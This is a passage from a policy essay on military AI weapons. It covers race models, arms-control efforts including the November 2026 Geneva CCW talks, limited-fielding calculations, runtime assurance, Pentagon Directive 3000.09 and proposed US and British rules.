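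His best example of skipped tests had little to do with a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, can lose lift dangerously if it descends too fast. Its developers planned 103 tests of this problem and carried out 33. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed this way, killing 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. No treaty with another country would have prevented that crash, and funding deadlines can also rush the testing of AI weapons.

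The race models only partly fit AI weapons. In both, one side wins and takes all the benefit, but armed forces buy many kinds of AI weapon over many years, and a lead in small drones may last only months. For most weapons, then, decisiveness is probably low, and coming second probably does little harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect states developing conventional weapons, such as a new tank or fighter jet, to cut few corners even against a bitter rival, because the loser of such a race ends up only slightly worse off than the winner. If this is right, openness about AI weapons is more likely to reduce risk than to increase it. A theatre-wide targeting network might be an exception, because the side that had it first could perhaps win a war before the other caught up.

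The models also treat safety only as a competitive disadvantage. But reliability is part of a weapon's performance, since a drone that cannot tell a tank from a tractor wastes its warhead. Even a selfish army therefore has a reason to test, though it has a weaker reason to test for failures that mostly harm others, such as attacks on neutral ships.

In another respect, the basic models are too optimistic about weapons, because they count only the winner's accidents. Rival armies can field weapons at the same time, and both can cause accidents. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, both sides in the model became less careful, because each got a smaller share of the benefit from its own precautions.

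### What an agreement could change

An agreement can make the two-country game safer by punishing a country that fields the weapon alone, making accidents rarer or less harmful, or giving each side a better estimate of what the other is doing.

A country can punish a rival for breaking an agreement to wait by fielding the weapon too, without needing a court. Suppose the two countries make their choice every year, with p = 0.1, and each values next year's results at 80% of this year's. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gains 1 a year until its rival notices. After that, both field the weapon and lose 2 a year. With these numbers, a country benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for at least five years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies that agree to slow down. The longer a company's progress stays hidden, the bigger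 the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. The temptation could be greater for countries, because a country might use its secret lead in a war.

Violations of an agreement on AI weapons would be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI weapons with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone's software will wait for a person to choose the target. Katzke and Futerman observe that verification has worked best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. A small AI drone built from commercial parts meets neither condition, though they think a superintelligence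 project would meet both.

Inspectors could count large drone boats or visit the factories that make them. But a limit on all drones would require countries to give up weapons that people steer, and Russia and Ukraine are unlikely to accept that during a war. Arms control between the great powers is also weak. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

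*The IAEA Solution*, from GovAI, models another kind of bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The United States is unlikely to give China better targeting software, but it could share test methods or accident reports, and it would benefit if China's weapons made fewer mistakes near American ships.

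### The Political Declaration and the nuclear statement

The broadest American initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in 2023. Countries that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously for its intended uses throughout its life, teach users its limits, and build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

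The declaration could lower p in countries that follow it. But it is not legally binding, sets no passing mark for tests, and provides no inspectors. Because America's main rivals stayed out, it cannot reassure the United States about them. Other governments could judge American compliance partly from public test reports, but this became harder when the Pentagon took DOT&E's reports off its website.

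China did join the United States in a much narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two-country game suggests why this was easier to agree on. If a nuclear accident means a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, and automating the launch still gains only 2, waiting is better whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. Both leaders probably wanted to keep that decision in human hands even without an agreement.

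The Lima statement mainly helps each side believe that the other keeps humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check this, since the relevant software runs in secret command centres. The statement covers only that decision and does not restrict AI in nuclear warning systems. A president who has five minutes to approve what an AI system recommends would still comply with the statement.

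### Rules for drones that meet

Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed one another, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, avoid mock attacks and signal their intentions. The two navies met every year to review incidents. Neither had to give up any ships, which made the agreement easier to accept. The United States and China adopted non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014.

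These rules were written for crews that can see a signal and answer a radio. In 2021 Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might require an uncrewed boat to broadcast a code showing that nobody is aboard, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and never point a weapon at them. Each government could name an officer who can recall its boats at any hour. Both sides could keep armed autonomous boats out of certain waters. A ship's radar and cameras would record most violations.

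Such rules could greatly reduce the risk of an exchange of fire if navies followed them. In the earlier example of 100,000 patrols a year, mistaken attacks led to a roughly 40% chance of an exchange within five years. If the rules prevented four out of five of those attacks, the chance would fall to about 10%. The recall officer could lower it further by explaining a mistake before the other side retaliates.

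Safer encounters might, however, encourage navies to send out more autonomous boats, much as a lower p leads both countries in the game to field the weapon. Where countries would field the weapons anyway, safer encounters are a clear benefit. At p = 0.1 both countries in the game already field the weapon, and cutting p to 0.05 reduces each country's loss from 2 to 1.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

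The most ambitious attempt at binding rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Autonomous weapons have been on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations meeting report (2025). In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on them to work towards completing those elements "with a view to future negotiations". The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according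 to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

A majority of states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. According to the legal news service Jurist, supporters argued that governments had written the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions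 in mind.

Russia and the United States were the main opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and pointed to an earlier paper where it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's argument is partly right, since an army that attacks civilians with an autonomous weapon can already break the law. But existing law does not set a maximum failure rate or limit how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised.

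*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a specific sequence of drafts. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, supporters had accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still told states to negotiate and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both elements, and by 3:30 the text contained neither.

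Under the final decision, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. That is partly true, because the experts' previous task was to draft only elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate them. Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result.

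The number of countries that support a treaty is weak evidence of whether it would restrain those most likely to field these weapons, because a state with no plans to build them loses almost nothing by giving up the advantage. Russia is using AI drones in a war, and the United States is planning a command for them. China defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that it could sign a treaty on those terms and keep nearly everything it is building. Even the treaty that the majority wanted would have covered autonomous weapons but probably not targeting software like Maven.

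Løvold thinks supporters will now have to look outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, without Russia, China or the United States. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put its neighbours in the same position.

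## Can AI weapons be fielded in a way that limits the damage if they fail?

The Geneva decision leaves governments to set their own limits on AI weapons until at least 2028. An army can field a weapon on a limited basis by restricting where it operates, what it attacks, who approves its shots and how many the army buys, though each limit makes the weapon less useful.

### A calculation with three options

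Suppose a government estimates a 10% chance of war and a 60% chance that its new AI weapon will work. If it fields the weapon everywhere and war comes, it gains 30 if the weapon works and loses 40 if it fails, compared with waiting. If it fields the weapon only for one narrow job, it gains 10 if the weapon works and loses 5 if it fails, and the chance of working rises to 90% because the job is easier.

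| Option | Chance of working | Result in a war if it works | Result in a war if it fails | Average in a war | Average with a 10% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field fully | 60% | 30 | −40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Field with limits | 90% | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Wait | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the weapon works when fully fielded. Full fielding beats waiting when 30q is more than 40(1 − q), or when q is above 57%. It beats limited fielding if it averages more than 8.5 in a war, which requires q to be above about 69%. Officials could easily disagree about whether q is 55% or 70%, yet full fielding is the worst of the three options at 55% and the best at 70%.

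The chance of war does not affect the ranking, because raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies every result by five. In this example, then, the likelihood of war is not a reason to prefer full fielding.

That changes once the example includes peacetime accidents. If full fielding causes accidents whose harm averages 0.5, it is worth −0.3 and waiting is better. At a 50% chance of war, full fielding would be worth 0.5 even with the same harm from accidents, because the weapon is more likely to be needed.

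The example also ignores deterrence, which could matter more than anything in the table. Suppose war itself counts as a loss of 100. Full fielding then becomes the best option if it lowers the chance of war from 10% to 9%, and the worst if it raises the chance to 11%, for example by alarming a rival. Nobody can estimate the chance of war to within one percentage point.

Limited fielding also produces evidence, a benefit the table omits. If a year of limited use showed for certain whether the weapon worked, the government could field it fully only if it did. That would be worth 1.8 (10% × 60% × 30) instead of 0.2. Real use never gives certainty, but partial evidence would still help.

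### Limits on place, time and target

A weapon's *operating envelope* is the places, targets, times and conditions its owner permits. Narrowing the envelope can prevent most mistakes without changing the software. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of tanks but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. In a mountain valley with 20 tanks and five civilian vehicles, it would pick out 18 tanks and almost certainly no civilian vehicles. In a town with 20 tanks and 3,000 civilian vehicles, it would still pick out 18 tanks, but also about 30 civilian vehicles.

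These limits keep the drone out of the town, where the army may need it most. An enemy that works out the limits can also avoid the drones by moving its tanks into the town, or by attacking at night if the drones fly only by day. And conditions can change faster than the orders, for example if refugees fill a valley that was empty the day before.

Defence is often the easiest job to start with, because a gun that shoots down missiles stays close to the ship it protects and people are too slow to do the work by hand. The Pentagon is already hurrying in this area. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that take out drones. But a defensive weapon can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003, and the risk is greater when the sky is crowded.

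An army can also begin with weapons that attack only military equipment. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their signals and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Matching a radar signal is much easier than judging whether a man with a bag is a soldier. But the enemy can hide from such a drone by switching the radar off, and people may be standing next to the radar when the drone hits it.

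### Human approval and supervision

A weapon that requires human approval proposes a target and waits for a person to say yes, while a supervised weapon attacks unless a person stops it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as suitable for supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, according to Just Security.

Both arrangements need a working radio link, so a drone that needs approval to attack can become useless when jammed. Both also take time. If one person supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible target every two minutes, that person has six seconds per decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a Maven user could go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks.

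An imperfect reviewer can still prevent many mistaken strikes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The army then strikes 855 right targets and 50 wrong ones, so the share of wrong targets falls from 10% to about 5.5%. A second reviewer might not halve the mistakes again, because both reviewers will approve the same mistake if they look at the same outdated record, as staff apparently did before the strike on the school at Minab.

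Approval can also go out of date before the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and at 40 kilometres an hour they could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where they were seen, an area of about 560 square kilometres. If the drones search that area and attack any tank they find, the drones are choosing the targets, even though a person approved the mission.

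### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance*, the use of a simpler program to override a complex one, works in three steps:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as turning left to follow a vehicle.
2. The monitor checks whether that action would break a rule, such as crossing a boundary or flying too low.
3. If it would, a backup program takes control and does something safe, such as climbing or flying home.

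Engineers only have to prove that the monitor and backup will work. Both are small programs with fixed rules, so this is far easier than proving that the AI will behave well.

The US Air Force has used a similar system in F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the AI. The computer compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the computer rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least a dozen pilots, some of whom had passed out.

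A monitor that keeps an AI weapon inside a set area needs a margin for error, which shrinks the area where the weapon can work. If a drone flies at 50 metres a second and the monitor checks its position once a second, the drone may travel 50 metres between checks. If it needs another 100 metres to turn and jamming makes its position uncertain by 200 metres, the monitor has to turn it back 350 metres before the boundary. That margin hardly matters at sea but could rule out using the drone in a narrow street.

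The greater weakness is that a monitor can check only what simple software can measure. It can keep a drone inside a set area, stop it after 30 minutes and prevent it from attacking near a listed hospital. But it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, because that would take another image-recognition model with the same problems as the drone's own.

The backup also has to be safe. A missile can dive into the sea, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane is a hazard, as the Navy found when more than a dozen of its drone boats went idle. An enemy might even trigger the backup on purpose, by broadcasting false satellite signals that place every drone outside the permitted area so that the monitors call off the whole attack.

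### Small batches and different software

An army can buy 50 drones, then 500, then 5,000, and move to the next batch only if the last one meets conditions it wrote down beforehand. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 flights. If each drone flies ten times, the fault has a 39% chance of appearing in the first batch and a more than 99% chance of appearing in the second. The army would very probably find the fault before it bought the last 5,000.

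If each of the first two batches takes six months, the large order comes a year late. A batch also reveals only the faults that appear in the conditions where it is used, so it won't expose a weakness to a jamming signal that the enemy is saving for war. And officials who have already promised 5,000 drones may lower the standard if the first 50 fall short. The Autonomous Warfare Command's newly approved mission, quoted in Vincent's report, is partly to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Planners could pause to gather evidence while carrying out that mission, but it does not require them to.

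Weapons fielded in small batches may also escape scrutiny. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A new weapon used by only one company of soldiers would fall below that threshold.

Buying different software for different drones protects against a fault that all copies of one program share. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing completely on the day of battle. If the army divides its drones between two such models whose faults are unrelated, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in 10,000. But if the second model fails half the times that the first one does, the chance falls only by half, to one in 200. In that case, the chance of losing at least half the drones also rises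 from 1% to 1.5%.

Using different sensors may protect better than using different suppliers, since a decoy that fools a camera will not necessarily fool a radar. It also requires a second set of spare parts and extra testing and training.

### Proven forces as a reserve

Older forces can limit the damage from a failure by doing the job when the AI weapon cannot. Suppose an army must destroy 60 vehicles a day to hold a line. Its artillery can destroy 40 and its new drones 50, more than enough together. If the drones fail, the army is 20 short and may have to retreat slowly. If it had sold half its artillery to pay for the drones, it would be 40 short and might collapse.

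This arrangement is the most expensive because the army pays for two forces to do overlapping work. It is also the only one that helps after a complete failure, whatever the cause. It does not work if the guns are too far away to arrive in time, or if their crews have spent their training days learning to fly drones.

The arrangements work better together because they fail for different reasons. If jamming cuts off the person who approves the shots, a monitor on board can still keep the drone inside its area. A person with a working video link can often recognise a tractor, which the monitor cannot do. Keeping the first batch small means fewer drones are in the air if both fail.

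### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already contains several of these ideas. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define that phrase. It bans no type of weapon and sets no maximum failure rate.

The testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must show that a weapon works under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new instructions. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly, and they test later changes to make sure the safety features still work.

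The proof required depends on the possible harm. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. Such broad wording is sensible for a document that covers everything from small drones to warships, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the officials who review each weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval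 no longer covers it. A new AI model could therefore require another review, but officials decide whether the change is large enough.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment such as missiles or drones
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
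- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons still have to pass the tests. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies when an operator chooses a target such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. This wording probably rules out telling a semi-autonomous drone to attack any tank in a province, but it does not settle what the drone may do once the chosen formation has scattered.

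In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing, so an urgent weapon still formally needs its tests. But the directive is only department policy, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive those tests. Under the 2026 defence law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver of the directive within 30 days and explain why. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report again if the waiver lasts longer than planned.

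The Pentagon's directive provides a way to approve autonomous weapons, but even officials misdescribe the rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an Army colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. In June 2026 a Pentagon official made a similar claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

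Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). According to Just Security, there were no known reports by July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The review may have stopped some such weapons, or nobody may have asked for approval.

The directive's largest gap is targeting software. The directive covers weapons, so software like Maven can fall outside it even when it influences thousands of strikes.

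### The update due in September

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing the new version. An earlier law requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, but it can do so in private.

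Before the deadline, people disagreed about how much the update mattered. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he worried that the Pentagon would move too fast and make it easier to kill people. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Horowitz is probably right about weapons that might hit American troops, but he is less likely to be right about weapons that mainly endanger foreign civilians.

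### What Congress has proposed

Any defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote, so several members of Congress want to put its main rules into law. On 8 June, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a detailed version, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would sort autonomous weapons into two levels by the danger to people if they fail, require reviews before prototyping and again before fielding, and ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

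One clause would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody watches continuously from the bill's rules, after finding it safer and more reliable for its job than supervised alternatives. The Pentagon would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any one of them could block the exemption within 30 days. This is a reasonable way to accommodate machines that make fewer mistakes than people, if the Pentagon has honest figures for both.

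In other respects the bill is looser than the directive. Each review would stay valid for three years and cover "substantially similar" variants, although a developer may replace an AI model several times a year. The bill would exempt supervised defensive weapons from its testing rules as well as from senior review, while the directive exempts them only from the review. The directive's tests would still apply to these weapons unless someone waived or rewrote the directive.

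The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, with support from its Republican majority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require ways for an operator to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. That database could eventually supply the error rates missing from the debate. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

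Making the tests law would put them beyond the Barrier Removal Board's reach, so an official in a hurry would have to ask Congress.

The House draft instead gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the person responsible for each use of force. It would also extend the rules to AI that helps with planning or recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Of the proposals in Congress, this one is the most relevant to a strike like the one at Minab, where people fired the missiles but software recommended the target.

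None of this was law by early December. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers published versions that day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that some differences remained. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed boats, standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and access to the testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had taken offline. The rules in the summer drafts will take effect only if they survive in the final text and Trump signs it.

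Other Democrats, including Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand, introduced separate bills. The committee used large parts of Kelly's bill but left out Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which would have gone further than a ban on AI decisions to launch them.

### British rules

Britain's rules are based on the use of AI rather than the autonomy of the weapon. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers everything from office software to weapons across the armed forces. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks before using it and throughout its life, and the riskiest projects need higher-level approval.

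Targeting software like Maven would therefore come under the British rules, even if a person approved every strike. The United States would need something like the House proposal to cover such software. But the American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons, because it names the officials who must approve them and lists the exemptions.

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It also says weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as America's "appropriate levels of human judgment". In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. Neither country publishes a maximum failure rate, so a weapon could probably pass review in one and be rejected in the other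 for reasons no outsider would see.

### Do limits survive a war?

One objection to all these arrangements is that armies abandon limits when they are losing or when the limits lead to deaths. In 1930 the United States signed a treaty that generally required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. The Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Patriot crews also switched to the automatic mode in 1991, against the Army's original guidance.

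AI weapons may lose their limits even faster. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate autonomously and that only policy and doctrine keep them semi-autonomous. Removing human approval from such a weapon may take only a change of settings. The duty to notify Congress of a waiver would not do much to slow this down. If the Pentagon waived the review on the first day of a war as long as the 39-day campaign against Iran, the notice might not reach Congress until nine days before the war ended.

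Some limits are much harder to remove than others. A general can cancel an order restricting a drone's use in a minute, but nobody can quickly give the drone a larger battery, a new sensor or a bigger warhead. A drone that can fly for only 20 minutes cannot search a city for a day, whatever its orders are, and an army that has bought 500 drones cannot suddenly use 5,000. Software limits fall in between. They will last longer if changing them requires a signed update from outside the unit, though that may also delay a change the unit badly needs.

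War can also make armies more careful. The Air Force restricted Patriot's firing in response to allied deaths in the shootdowns of 2003, but mistakes that kill civilians on the other side may not produce the same pressure.

Loosening a limit is sometimes the right decision. Once a war has begun, the risk of starting one by accident matters less, and a few weeks of combat can provide better evidence than years of trials. An army can decide in peacetime what evidence would justify loosening each limit and who must approve it. It might, for example, let its anti-ship drones operate closer to shipping lanes after 50 attacks without hitting a neutral vessel. Commanders could still overrule the written standard, but they would have to sign the decision.
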